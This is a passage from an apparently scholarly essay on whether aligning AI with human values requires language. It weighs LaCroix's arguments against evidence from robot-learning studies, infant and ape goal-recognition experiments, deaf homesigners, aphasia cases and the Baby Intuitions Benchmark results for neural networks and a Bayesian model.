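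He also calls language "uniquely robust" as a way of transferring information, which *Show or Tell?* gives some reason to question. In that experiment, learners steered an on-screen robot towards objects that gained or lost them points. They saw shapes and colours but not the points. After each of ten rounds, a teacher who could see the points either typed messages or replayed the round as a demonstration. Some teachers could also see the shapes and colours, and others couldn't. These were the average scores of 164 pairs:

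| Teaching method | Teacher saw the shapes and colours | Teacher didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

Players with no teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see what the learners saw barely helped. These teachers mostly commented on position, such as which corner had been best, and that was little use in the next round. Demonstrations worked equally well whether or not the teachers could see what the learners saw. A robot whose sensors detect different features than Anna sees could have the same trouble with her words.

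The experiment also gives LaCroix some support. The most valuable objects had a particular combination of colour and shape, and only learners who received typed messages from a teacher who could see that combination gave it its proper weight. A teacher can write "pink circle", but if the teacher just picks one up, the learner can't tell whether the colour, the shape or both mattered. Learners also couldn't reply to ask what a teacher meant, and a two-way conversation might have cleared up the confusion.

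### The argument from brittle objectives

LaCroix's second argument is an analogy with the history of AI. Early researchers wrote explicit rules for what a program should do in each situation. This worked for simple tasks, but the number of situations grew too quickly for anyone to write all the rules. Machine learning did better because its programs learn how to act from data, but their designers still fix the objective function in advance. LaCroix thinks objectives will have to become flexible too. People's values also change, so a system can't just learn them once during training. Somebody has to be able to tell it about the changes, and he thinks that takes language.

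Others agree that revision is needed. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, describes alignment as an iterative, two-way process between people and machines. But the history LaCroix tells could equally support the opposite conclusion about language. Explicit rules failed partly because people couldn't put their intuitive knowledge into a form a program could use, and learning from examples succeeded because they didn't have to. Values may well be similar. Anna might be unable to describe how she likes her kitchen but know at once when something is out of place. LaCroix could correctly reply that English is far more flexible than a programming language, but the argument would then rest on the merits of English and get little help from the analogy.

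Assistance games already allow some flexibility without words, as the Minecraft assistant's response to corrections showed. However, that assistant could consider only goals its designers had allowed for, and each game had one fixed goal. If Anna's father gets his diagnosis on Tuesday and the designers of her robot never included health among her possible reasons, the robot may notice that she is using less sugar, but it can't learn why.

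### Watching Anna or asking her

LaCroix acknowledges that inverse reinforcement learning, which learns an objective from behaviour, may be an exception to his second argument, but he gives three reasons why it is inadequate.

The most familiar argument for this view is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. LaCroix compares this to Wittgenstein's problem of rule-following, but that problem affects words as well. In Saul Kripke's version, someone who has only added numbers below 57 might have meant by "plus" an operation that matches addition for those numbers but gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Their past use of the word can't settle which operation they meant. So if the problem rules out learning values from what Anna does, it also rules out learning them from what she says. People get round it in conversation by relying on shared expectations about what others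 are likely to mean, and an observer can use the same kind of expectations about actions.

Both sorts of ambiguity also arise in everyday robot tasks. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to carry a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Someone who demonstrates a route that curves around the laptop may want to protect the laptop, keep the mug near the person, or just move in curves. If they only say "Stay away", the instruction doesn't specify what to avoid. Together, the route and the words indicate that the robot should avoid the laptop.

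The researchers had a language model compare the demonstrated route with the shortest one and complete the vague instruction. A second language model then marked which of 19 numbers describing the scene mattered. For the numbers that didn't matter, training added this penalty:

penalty = Σ (1 − *m*ⱼ) × | *r*(scene with number *j* altered) − *r*(scene) |

Here *r* is the learned reward, and *m*ⱼ is 1 if number *j* matters and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty discourages the robot from treating an incidental detail of the demonstration, such as where the table stood, as part of what the person wanted. The method did up to 15 per cent better than earlier ones and needed up to 4.7 times less data. Those earlier methods also used language, so the figures measure the benefit of using it well and don't show how much better it is than having none. Even so, Hwang and colleagues make a good case that words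 and demonstrations each supply information the other lacks.

LaCroix's next reason is that behaviour is only a proxy for values, and that inverse reinforcement learning falsely assumes the observed behaviour is optimal. The simplest methods did assume this, but most allow for at least some mistakes, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already inferred goals from plans that fail. He is right that behaviour is a proxy. Anna may bake a cake because her guest expects one, though she would rather not eat sugar. But what she says is also a proxy. She may tell the robot she wants to give up sugar and be annoyed when it hides the biscuits. Language does have an advantage, because she can say which of her actions she regrets.

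His last reason is that asking people what they want is much quicker than watching them until it becomes clear. This is hard to dispute, at least when people know what they want. Suppose what Anna wants the robot to do depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether her father is visiting and whether the oven is already on. A robot that assumes nothing about how her wishes depend on these facts would have to see what she does in all 1,024 possible situations, while she could explain the rule in a sentence.

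### Necessary or just very useful

Speed alone doesn't make language necessary, and there are other ways to get a lot of information across, such as a shared prior. In the number game, suppose both players know that Anna picks seven nine times out of ten and otherwise picks any of the other nine numbers with equal probability. The robot can then be right 90 per cent of the time without any signal, by guessing seven. The information it lacks falls from an average of 3.3 bits to about 0.8, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In the kitchen, if the robot knows that at most two of the ten facts matter to Anna, only 472 rules are possible, and a few dozen well-chosen situations are enough to tell them apart.

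LaCroix could fairly ask where the prior comes from. People get much of theirs from what others tell them, and many machines now get theirs from text. The robot also can't learn about recent changes from its prior.

A long demonstration can convey that kind of information in surprising detail. Picking one goal out of the more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in the Minecraft experiment takes over 1,300 bits if all of them are equally likely. People conveyed enough of this through their building for the assistant to do useful work, though they still had to place most of the blocks themselves. People can also deliberately make their actions more informative, as Ho and colleagues found with the coloured tiles. LaCroix's objections are mostly about watching somebody who isn't trying to inform anyone, so they are weaker against deliberate demonstration.

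Whether the Minecraft assistant is a counterexample depends on what "robust" means. LaCroix writes that "simple communication channels will allow for the alignment of simple values", while robust alignment in complex environments needs "robust (linguistic) communication". If robust alignment just means the kind that people achieve through language, the claim is true by definition and no wordless machine could be a counterexample. The preprint also has a better standard, which ties robustness to how close the alignment is, given what is at stake. That standard doesn't mention language, so a wordless system could in principle meet it.

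The Minecraft goals are numerous and detailed, but they are simple in kind, because each one specifies only where ten sorts of material should go. None of them involves a reason, an exception, a promise or somebody else's feelings. LaCroix's claim is most convincing for aims that do. Anna can show the robot a finished table setting much more easily than she can show it "only if he asks". On this reading, the need for language depends on the type of aim rather than the amount of information. LaCroix's first argument doesn't quite establish this.

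Neither of LaCroix's arguments shows that alignment without language is impossible, and he himself says that each gives "some reason" to believe the main claim. They support the weaker claim well. A claim of intermediate strength is that language is necessary in practice. LaCroix points out that when the stakes are high, nobody can wait to observe enough behaviour. If a guest has a severe nut allergy, the robot mustn't learn about it by seeing what happens when the guest eats nuts. Anna might get the warning across by pushing the nuts away and shaking her head, but the robot might conclude that she dislikes nuts.

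Alternatively, the crucial requirement may be an ability rather than language. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) argue in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* that strong alignment requires a system to understand and reason about people's intentions, and about how their actions bring about the effects they want. Weak alignment only produces satisfactory answers in common situations. A robot with this ability might serve Anna quite well even if she never spoke to it, while a robot that lacks it might follow her instructions literally and still misunderstand them. Language would then be one source of evidence about her intentions, though often the best one.

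### Whether language models meet the condition

LaCroix didn't think large language models gave any reason for optimism. He argued that the models learn the form of language but not its meaning, that people read meaning into their output, and that the models have no understanding of any kind. He also warned against confusing usefulness with alignment. Companies train models on human feedback, which makes them more useful but, in his view, doesn't align them with human values.

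The question of meaning is still open. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a position close to his. When someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. They argue that a language model has no such intentions, so nothing determines what its sentences mean. Some opponents say that a model's words refer to things through a causal chain leading back to those things. Others compare its output to a photocopy, which keeps the original's meaning although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that not every effect represents its cause, and that a copy is meaningful only if the process preserves the original's meaning. They deny that language models preserve it. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, considers it a pressing question whether systems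 without minds or intentions can take part in language.

LaCroix's argument doesn't depend on the answer. He accepts that a functional grasp of language may be enough to solve some of the problems that unequal information causes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also grant that people gain knowledge from what models write by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it. If Anna types "seven" and the machine picks seven, the number game is over, however the question about meaning is settled. By late 2026, people routinely give language models long written instructions, correct them in ordinary sentences and get revised work back. The language model that completed "Stay away" for the robot arm did, on a small scale, what LaCroix says language is for. His claim that models have no form of understanding is therefore no longer tenable if understanding means being able to use what people tell them.

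He anticipated something like this, and wrote that if a model came to understand language and moved us towards better-aligned AI, it would be further evidence for his claim. Such a model would fit the claim, but it wouldn't show that language was necessary. The real test would be whether a machine could serve complicated human aims well without any language.

LaCroix's condition is that the principal and the agent can communicate, so putting a language model inside Anna's robot doesn't meet it either if she still gives the robot no words. The model's training on text gives the robot a better prior about people in kitchens, but Anna still has no way to tell it that she is an exception.

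*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) shares LaCroix's scepticism about models but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that language models have no goals, intentions or values, so alignment must mean constraining what a model produces and how people receive it, rather than matching two parties' goals, and that institutions are responsible for much of this work. Those constraints still have to be based on information about what people want, so the case for language still holds, but the number game illustrates it poorly if only one player has goals.

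LaCroix's most pessimistic suggestion was that if giving a machine language is as hard as building human-level AI, then aligning a suitably complex system is impossible. That doesn't follow, because a hard problem may still be solvable, and engineers have since built machines that can use much of what people tell them. His warning about usefulness still holds, because a machine can understand exactly what Anna asked for and do something else.

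## Whether people and animals without language recognise goals

LaCroix's claim is about alignment, which requires much more of a machine than recognising that someone wants a cake. But if even recognising a goal required language, the first three views would fail regardless of what alignment requires. Psychologists have tested whether goal recognition needs language by studying infants, apes, deaf adults who never had a language to learn, and people who lost most of their language through brain damage. None of these groups is a perfect stand-in for a silent observer. Infants hear speech from birth, apes in research centres live around people who talk, and the people with brain damage had talked for decades before their injuries.

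### Infants watching a hand

Amanda Woodward published the best-known test in 1998. As *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes it, infants watch a hand repeatedly reach out and grasp one of two toys until they lose interest. The experimenter then swaps the toys' positions. On some trials the hand reaches to the new place for the same toy, and on others it reaches to the old place for the other toy. Infants who had noticed only the movement should look longer when the hand takes a new path. Nine-month-olds and six-month-olds instead looked longer when the hand took the old path to the other toy, and five-month-olds showed the same pattern more weakly.

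Infants didn't do this for just anything that touched a toy. Nine-month-olds showed no such pattern when an object about the size of an arm touched it, and neither did six-month-olds when a lifeless object with finger-like parts grasped it. But the effect also seems oddly fragile for an understanding of goals. Guajardo and Woodward, in *Is Agency Skin Deep?*, found that 7- and 12-month-olds stopped treating a grasp as goal-directed when the hand wore a glove, even though an adult would plainly see that a person was involved.

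Practice at reaching seems to help infants understand other people's reaches, but they can manage without it. This matters for a system with a camera and no arms, which would be at a disadvantage if understanding a reach depended on having made one. Three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up, look equally long at both outcomes in Woodward's test. Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013) gave infants of three and a half months Velcro gloves, which let them lift a ball. Only infants with this practice later looked longer when somebody reached in a needless arc. However, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) found the same reaction in untrained infants of that age when the actor's hand was bare. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, also concludes that infants can infer a reacher's goal without having reached for anything.

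Looking longer at a finished action is also easier for infants than predicting the action. Cannon and Woodward reported in 2012 that infants look ahead to the toy a hand is about to take. When other researchers repeated the experiment, infants instead looked ahead along the earlier path of movement, whether or not the moving object was human.

### Infants and efficient action

Woodward's test shows at most that infants connect a hand with a toy. Inverse planning also assumes that people take sensible routes to what they want, and Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested whether infants expect this. Their animation, as Wik (2021) describes it in *Teleological Stance*, showed a small ball move towards a larger one, stop at a barrier, go back, then jump over the barrier and touch the larger ball. Once the infants had lost interest,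 the researchers removed the barrier. The small ball then either jumped as before, with nothing in its way, or went straight across.

Infants usually look longer at something new, but these infants looked longer at the old jump than at the new straight path, as if the jump no longer made sense. For a second group, the barrier had stood behind the ball from the start, so the jump had never been necessary. These infants looked about equally at the two paths. Gergely and colleagues suggested that they had stopped trying to predict an agent that acted inefficiently, though the group was so small that the study could have missed a real difference.

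The same research group later put a screen in front of the place where the ball jumped. Twelve-month-olds looked longer if removing the screen revealed no obstacle. They had apparently inferred an obstacle from the jump, much as the adults in Baker and colleagues' second experiment used a person's path to infer where the food carts stood. Nine-month-olds showed no sign of making this inference. In Liu and Spelke's 2017 experiment, though, even six-month-olds who had seen an agent make only needless high jumps looked longer when it jumped too high over a low barrier than when it jumped just high enough.

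Most of these experiments tested no more than a few dozen infants, so their combined results are more informative. Wik pooled 15 papers covering 1,020 infants between 3 and 15 months old. When the agent had previously acted efficiently, infants looked longer at the inefficient action by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. The difference was close to zero in the control conditions. The effect was largest at 12 to 14 months (0.83). At three and a half months it was 0.19, which could be due to chance. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so some studies that found little or no effect may not have been published.

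Infants may also be reacting to how the films look rather than to what happens in them. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, checked this in 76 studies of expectations about objects and agents, with 1,899 infants. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and about 1.7 seconds longer at new sights than at familiar ones. Infants who lost interest quickly in the first film reacted more strongly to new sights but no more strongly to unexpected events, which suggests that visual novelty does not explain both differences. Kunin and colleagues found mixed signs of publication bias, and correcting for it reduced the effect of unexpectedness from 0.29 standard deviations to 0.17 or 0.23, depending on the method. They also found that this effect weakened with age, while Wik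 found that the effect of inefficiency grew, so it is unclear how this ability develops over the first year.

### Helping without a request

An observer that recognises a person's goal should be able to help with it. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2006) tested 24 infants aged 18 months in ten situations where an adult had a problem. In one, he dropped a clothes peg and reached for it without success. In the matching control, he threw it down on purpose and didn't reach for it. In six of the ten situations, the infants helped more often when he needed help than in the control, and 22 of them helped at least once. They responded in about five seconds on average, usually before he had looked at them or said what was wrong. Three young chimpanzees raised by people also handed over things he was reaching for, but they didn't reliably help with other problems, such as a blocked cupboard.

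This experiment comes closest to what a household robot has to do, and its control is good because the peg ends up on the floor in both cases. But reaching practically points at the missing object, and the chimpanzees helped little when the goal was less obvious. The infants also had some language, since 18-month-olds understand many words, though nobody had to use words in the task.

Children also recognise goals well before they help people achieve them. Fourteen-month-olds can tell which of two objects somebody is reaching for, but toddlers don't help appropriately until well into their second year. An observer who doesn't help may therefore still have recognised the goal.

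Josep Call and colleagues (2004) asked whether chimpanzees can tell a person who won't give them food from one who can't. An experimenter held out food and then either withheld it, for instance by teasing, or tried to hand it over and failed, for instance by dropping it. Without any training, the chimpanzees begged and banged more, and left sooner, when the person was unwilling than when the person was unable. They got no food either way, so they evidently weren't judging by the outcome, but they could have been responding to the visible differences between teasing and fumbling.

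### Goals or just movements

Because of that difference in appearance, sceptics can argue that infants and apes know a great deal about how bodies behave without knowing anything about goals. An animal might have learned that people who pull food back rarely hand it over, and that people who fumble often do. An infant might have learned that hands return to things they have grasped.

Premack and Premack found the 1995 results interesting but thought they did not support the interpretation given to them. Gergely and Csibra accepted in 1997 that 12-month-olds might not be attributing any state of mind to the ball. They proposed that infants take a "teleological stance", connecting an action, the end it leads to and the obstacles in the way, without any notion of wanting or believing. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates this with the chicken that crossed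 the road. One can say that it crossed to get to the other side, or that it crossed because it wanted to be there, and only the second explanation refers to a state of mind.

This concession weakens the first view very little, because both answers include the chicken's goal. Infants could recognise a goal without knowing that chickens, or people, have minds.

The evidence is harder to explain with rules about movement alone. Those rules must account for why infants expect a new path when the barrier is removed, why they expect a barrier behind the screen, and why six-month-olds expect a lower jump over a lower wall. A sceptic can write a separate rule for each case, or cover them all with the rule that things take the most efficient available route to where they are going, but that single rule restates the principle of rationality.

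Failed actions are a further good test because they never reach the end state. Brandone and Wellman (2009) showed infants a person reaching over a barrier for a ball and falling short. Once the barrier was gone, 10- and 12-month-olds looked longer at the same indirect reach than at a direct one, as they also did after seeing successful reaches. Eight-month-olds did so only after successful reaches. By ten months, infants seem able to work out a goal they haven't seen anyone achieve.

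The sceptical reading fits the glove results better, because an infant who looks for goals only when the hand is bare may be relying on a learned cue for when to look for them. Looking times are hard to interpret whichever reading is right. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that a long look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that most experiments can't be used to distinguish between these.

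### False beliefs in toddlers and apes

To explain why Anna opens the wrong cupboard for the sugar, an observer also has to consider what she believes. The usual test of this ability is a false-belief task, and *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the classic version. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and a second doll, Anne, moves it to a box. Children then have to say where Sally will think the marble is. They pass from about the age of four, a result that *Actions do not speak louder than words* calls highly robust. But the question is asked in words, so younger children might fail because they don't understand it, even if they can work out what Sally believes.

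Researchers built tests of belief reasoning that need no words. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person searched in a place that didn't fit her false belief about where an object was. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) found that 25-month-olds looked ahead to where a person with a false belief would search. For some years these results seemed to show that belief reasoning comes before most language.

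Later results have been much less kind to them:

- Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed twice to reproduce the 2007 result, with 48 children and then with 78.
- In *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, only 7 of 22 infants looked first at the place that matched the actor's false belief, which is no better than chance.
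- Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 toddlers with the original films. Two of the original authors took part.

In the last of these, only about half of the toddlers looked ahead to the right place even when no false belief was involved. This makes the result hard to interpret, because if toddlers don't anticipate the action at all, where they look can't show what they think the person believes. The failure therefore casts more doubt on the test than on the toddlers' understanding of beliefs.

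A large collaboration of laboratories then made new films to avoid this problem. According to *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), toddlers in the pilot studies did look ahead to where an agent's goal would take it. The main study tested whether participants distinguished an agent that knew where its target was from one that didn't, which is easier than recognising a false belief. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not. The researchers leave open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or just didn't show it.

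Even a child who passes a false-belief test may be doing something simpler than tracking beliefs. In *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) tested 81 children averaging 40 months old. The children distinguished an agent with a true belief from one with a false belief, but mostly treated the agent with the false belief as if it were simply ignorant. They may have noted only whether the agent saw the object move. Zawidzki argues on philosophical grounds that infants who pass wordless tests use an improved teleological stance, which tracks goals and sensible ways to achieve them without a concept of belief.

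Those who think young children reason about beliefs can also cite studies that use other methods. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, reports that toddlers judge characters by what they meant to do, even when a false belief about a toy's location keeps them from doing it. This result is harder to explain by eye movements alone. But it relies on toddlers' judgements of helpful and unhelpful characters, and a related finding, that infants prefer helpers, failed to replicate across 37 laboratories.

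Apes had failed false-belief tests for years before Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) showed them short films designed to hold their interest. In one, a person in an ape suit hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. While the man is away, the attacker moves to the other haystack and then leaves. The man comes back with a stick. Both haystacks are now empty, so an ape that looks at the first is not looking at the attacker's real location. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack as the man approached, 20 looked first at the one where he had last seen his attacker, which could be chance. A second film, about a stolen stone hidden under a box, gave a clearer result, with 17 out of 22.

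Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, notes that researchers had long thought reasoning about false beliefs was beyond other animals. Apes that look where a person will search could still be following a rule that people search where they last saw things. Kano and colleagues tried to rule this out in 2019 with two barriers that looked alike from a distance, though one was see-through up close. Apes could learn which kind they had only by going behind it. When a man later stood behind the barrier while somebody moved an object, only apes that knew the barrier as solid expected him to look in the old place. The man behaved the same way in both cases, so a rule about his behaviour alone can't explain the difference.

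*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* adds evidence from a task in which apes helped rather than only looked. This makes the evidence for apes surprisingly good, but it comes from few animals, and a similar test with toddlers gave less convincing results when other laboratories repeated it.

### Deaf adults who had no language to learn

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested whether watching people attentively for about 30 years, rather than the months infants have had, is enough to learn about minds. They studied four deaf Nicaraguan adults aged 26 to 35 whose hearing families didn't sign. The adults had little or no schooling and no contact with the Deaf community. Each communicated through homesign, a gesture system they had invented themselves. Homesign has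 some grammatical structure, but relatives understand only part of it and never use it with one another.

The researchers compared them with two other groups. One was six deaf adults from the first cohort of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf pupils began to create in the late 1970s and early 1980s when they came together at a school in Managua. These adults had a community and about ten years of schooling. The other group was eight hearing adults who had spoken Spanish from birth but had barely been to school. The comparison helped separate the effects of language from those of education.

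Three tasks dealt with what people see and with the past:

1. Two pictures stood back to back, such as a cat and a cap, and participants had to name the one the experimenter could see. Everyone succeeded.
2. An object such as a toy truck stood on a turntable, and participants picked the photograph that matched the experimenter's view. The groups did equally well, though one homesigner and one Spanish speaker mostly picked their own view.
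3. The experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck and laid it face down before the image appeared. She then replaced the duck with a truck and asked what the photograph would show. Everyone said the duck.

In the false-belief task, participants first made the mistake themselves. They saw plates with one, two and four cookies, chose the plate with four, and found that those cookies were ceramic. They also matched a pen with paper, a jug of water with a glass, and a matchbox with a candle or cigarettes, then found that the matchbox held a key. A newcomer who hadn't seen any of this then came in, and participants had to mark on a picture what he would choose. They earned a little money for each correct prediction.

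| Group | Predicted he would choose the fake cookies | Predicted he would expect matches |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners' mistakes were consistent. They predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real cookies and match the matchbox with the lock, as if he knew what they knew. They hadn't forgotten the trick, because anyone who forgot it would have gone by appearances and given the right answer. They could also handle the procedure. Warm-up trials with stickers had shown them how to mark a prediction and that other people may like different things. Once the newcomer had discovered the truth, they predicted his next choice correctly. The photograph task also suggests they could keep in mind something that no longer matched what they saw.

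The study tested only four homesigners, however. Half of the people in the comparison groups passed at least one of the two tests, and if homesigners had the same chance, all four would fail about one time in 16. Half of the Spanish speakers, who have a full language, also failed both tests, so something besides language matters, possibly schooling or practice with unfamiliar people. Gagne and Coppola also mention that deaf people often find that hearing people know things they themselves don't, and so may overestimate what a hearing person knows. The study did not measure where the homesigners looked, which might have revealed an understanding that their answers did not. But looking tests with deaf infants and children have found difficulties from as early as 17 months, so the homesigners might have failed those tests too.

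The study's biggest gap on the first point of dispute is that no task measured whether participants could recognise goals from actions. The sticker trials involved preferences, but some had obvious answers, and participants could learn from their mistakes. The study is good evidence that decades of watching people don't guarantee an understanding of false belief. But it gives no reason to think that the homesigners, who lived and worked among other people, couldn't tell what somebody was reaching for.

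### Acquiring an ability and exercising it

Language may help by supplying words for mental states. Pyers and Senghas (2009) compared the first cohort of Nicaraguan signers with a second cohort, who had learned the language from the first. When describing videos about beliefs and desires, first-cohort signers used fewer verbs for mental states, such as "know" and "believe". They also passed false-belief tests less often, although they were older. Gagne and Coppola recount that over the next two years these signers had more contact with such verbs and improved on some of the tests. The improvement is important because these adults already had decades of social experience, yet their performance changed when their language did.

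However, five of the six first-cohort signers in Gagne and Coppola's study had taken the same kind of hands-on test about ten years earlier, and they did no better the second time, so more years of life evidently weren't enough. If vocabulary was what they lacked, the new vocabulary should have helped here too. It may therefore improve some kinds of prediction but not others.

Some people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still reason about what others believe. Varley and Siegal (2000) tested S.A., a man with severe damage to the left side of his brain. He understood many single words but could not produce sentences or reliably understand ones whose meaning depended on grammar. He still passed false-belief tests and solved problems about cause and effect. Varley, Siegal and Want described a second such patient in 2001.

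The findings from S.A. and the homesigners are compatible if people need language to acquire an ability but not to use it afterwards. S.A. had a lifetime of conversation before his injury, so he may have learned about beliefs through sentences and kept that understanding after he lost the ability to use them. The homesigners never had those sentences to learn from. Two patients can't settle the matter, and both kept part of their vocabulary, but they do show that a person can work out a false belief without having intact grammar at the time.

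The same distinction applies to two of the ways a machine can work without language. A vision-language model that watches a silent Anna resembles S.A. in one respect, because it receives no sentences from her but has already learned from a great many. A network trained only on silent video is more like a homesigner. Evidence from S.A. therefore can't show that the video-only network would succeed, and evidence from the homesigners doesn't count against the vision-language model.

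### Whether goals and beliefs come apart

There is good evidence that recognising goals needs no language, but it is less clear whether recognising beliefs does. Before they can say much, infants connect a reach with the object reached for, expect others to take efficient routes, and recognise the goal of a failed attempt. Apes also respond to what people are trying to do. Each finding has a rival explanation, but sceptics need a different one for nearly every experiment.

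The claim that anticipating mistaken actions requires language is too strong. The apes in Krupenye and colleagues' study have no language, so if their result holds up, some of this ability doesn't depend on it. One proposal is that an early system, perhaps shared with other animals, guides where we look, and a later one, which may depend on language, lets us make deliberate predictions. That would fit the results from apes and homesigners, but it fits the toddlers' results less well, since the early system ought to have guided their eyes in the large 2025 study.

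False-belief tasks are also harder than most goal tasks, because the observer has to set aside what it knows. This difficulty could explain a gap in performance even if both kinds of task depend on a single ability. The homesigners' results on the photograph task suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation in their case, but that task involved no other person. The evidence therefore indicates that observers without language do better on goal tasks than on false-belief tasks, but leaves open whether the two depend on separate abilities.

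The split would matter to Anna even if her robot only had to recognise goals. Suppose the robot has seen someone put a key in the matchbox, and Anna then picks up the box. If the robot assumes she knows about the key, it will conclude that she wants to unlock something, when she is trying to light the candles on the cake.

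## How well machines read goals from sight

Infants can recognise what somebody is reaching for long before they can say so, but machines may not be able to. The most direct comparison comes from films that researchers designed for both.

### The same films for infants and networks

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns several classic infant experiments into silent animations. Simple shapes without eyes or limbs move around a floor seen from above. The viewer watches eight films in which one shape, the agent, behaves consistently, and then watches an expected ending and an unexpected one. As in Woodward's test, the unexpected ending usually looks more like the earlier films than the expected one does.

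The benchmark has six tasks in the version for infants:

| Task | What the agent does in the first eight films | Ending that should be surprising | 11-month-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Goes to the same one of two objects | The objects swap places and it goes to the other one | Surprised |
| Multi-agent | Goes to the same object in varying places | The same agent, not a new one, goes to the other object | No clear difference |
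| Inaccessible goal | Goes to the same object in varying places | It goes to the other object although it could still reach its usual one | No clear difference |
| Efficient agent | Goes round a barrier to an object | The barrier has gone but it still takes the detour | Surprised |
| Inefficient agent | Takes the same detour with no barrier there | It keeps taking detours (earlier studies disagree on whether this should surprise infants) | No clear difference |
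| Instrumental action | Fetches a key to remove a barrier round an object | It fetches the key although nothing blocks the object | No clear difference |

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the films to infants over Zoom while the caretakers kept their own eyes shut. In the first experiment, 26 infants saw only the goal-directed and efficient-agent tasks and succeeded on both. In the second, 58 infants saw all six tasks and succeeded on the same two. Some of the failures may be due to the films. In the multi-agent task, the new agent appeared only in the expected ending and may have held the infants' attention because it was new. The infants had also never handled anything like the key.

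The researchers gave the same films to three neural networks based on ToMnet, which learns a summary of each agent from its past behaviour. Two of them predicted the agent's next move, and the third predicted the whole next frame. The networks had learned from thousands of similar animations without text or labels, and they output only movements or pictures, so they worked without language in all three senses. The researchers measured each network's surprise by its largest prediction error during an ending.

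None of the three networks connected the agent with the object it had always chosen. One predicted that the agent would return to the same place, whichever object was now there, and the other two favoured neither the object nor the place. All three had higher errors when an efficient agent took a needless detour, and the difference was larger than the one in infants' looking times. But they didn't predict that an agent that had wasted effort before would now act efficiently. Stojnić and colleagues think infants expect efficiency by default, because infants' reactions to the two agents didn't differ detectably. That is weak evidence, since the infants' surprise at the inefficient agent wasn't statistically significant either.

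The networks hadn't learned what the key was for. Their errors rose when the agent fetched it needlessly in films with no barrier, but not when there was a barrier that wasn't blocking anything.

Stojnić and colleagues also calculated how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' across the six tasks. The distances were between 0.30 and 0.49. A model that was never surprised would be closer to the infants, at 0.14, partly because the infants themselves showed no clear surprise in four of the tasks.

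The networks had seen the elements of the test in training, but not in the same combinations. For example, whenever a training film included a choice between two objects, both were very close to the agent. ToMnet's original test was easier in this respect. The result shows that small networks of that period didn't generalise as infants do, but it can't show what a much larger network would learn from film.

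### Building in a model of agents

In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) tried the benchmark with a program that has built-in assumptions that agents have preferences and act more or less efficiently. The program uses the noisy-choice rule from inverse planning, but it estimates each agent's rationality parameter β from the eight films instead of having it set by hand.

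It learns preferences in a similar way. Suppose the agent chooses a blue object over a red one in all eight films. If the program began by treating every strength of preference as equally likely, the probability that the agent will choose blue again is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.9. The program then measures surprise at the last film in three ways:

1. It measures how far its probabilities for the agent's goal move during the film.
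2. It measures how far its estimate of the agent's efficiency moves.
3. It checks whether any observation was very improbable given everything before it.

The formula for the first is:

surprise about the goal = max over *t* of ½ Σ | P(goal at time *t*) − P(goal at the start) |

The sum covers all possible goals. If the agent goes to the red object, the probability of red rises from 0.1 to nearly 1, so the surprise is about 0.9. If it goes to the blue one, the surprise is about 0.1. The program turns each of the three measures into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies the results, so a film that is odd in one respect counts as odd overall.

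The figures below show how often each program judged the expected ending more plausible than the unexpected one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Task | Built-in model of agents | Best of the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred object | 99.7% | 48.3% |
| Separate agents | 99.2% | 50.3% |
| Inaccessible goal | 99.7% | 81.6% |
| Efficient action | 96.0% | 88.8% |
| Instrumental action | 98.5% | 79.9% |

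On the first task, the network that predicted agents would return to the same place scored only 26.3 per cent, far worse than guessing. It relied on a cue that had worked in every previous film but was misleading here.

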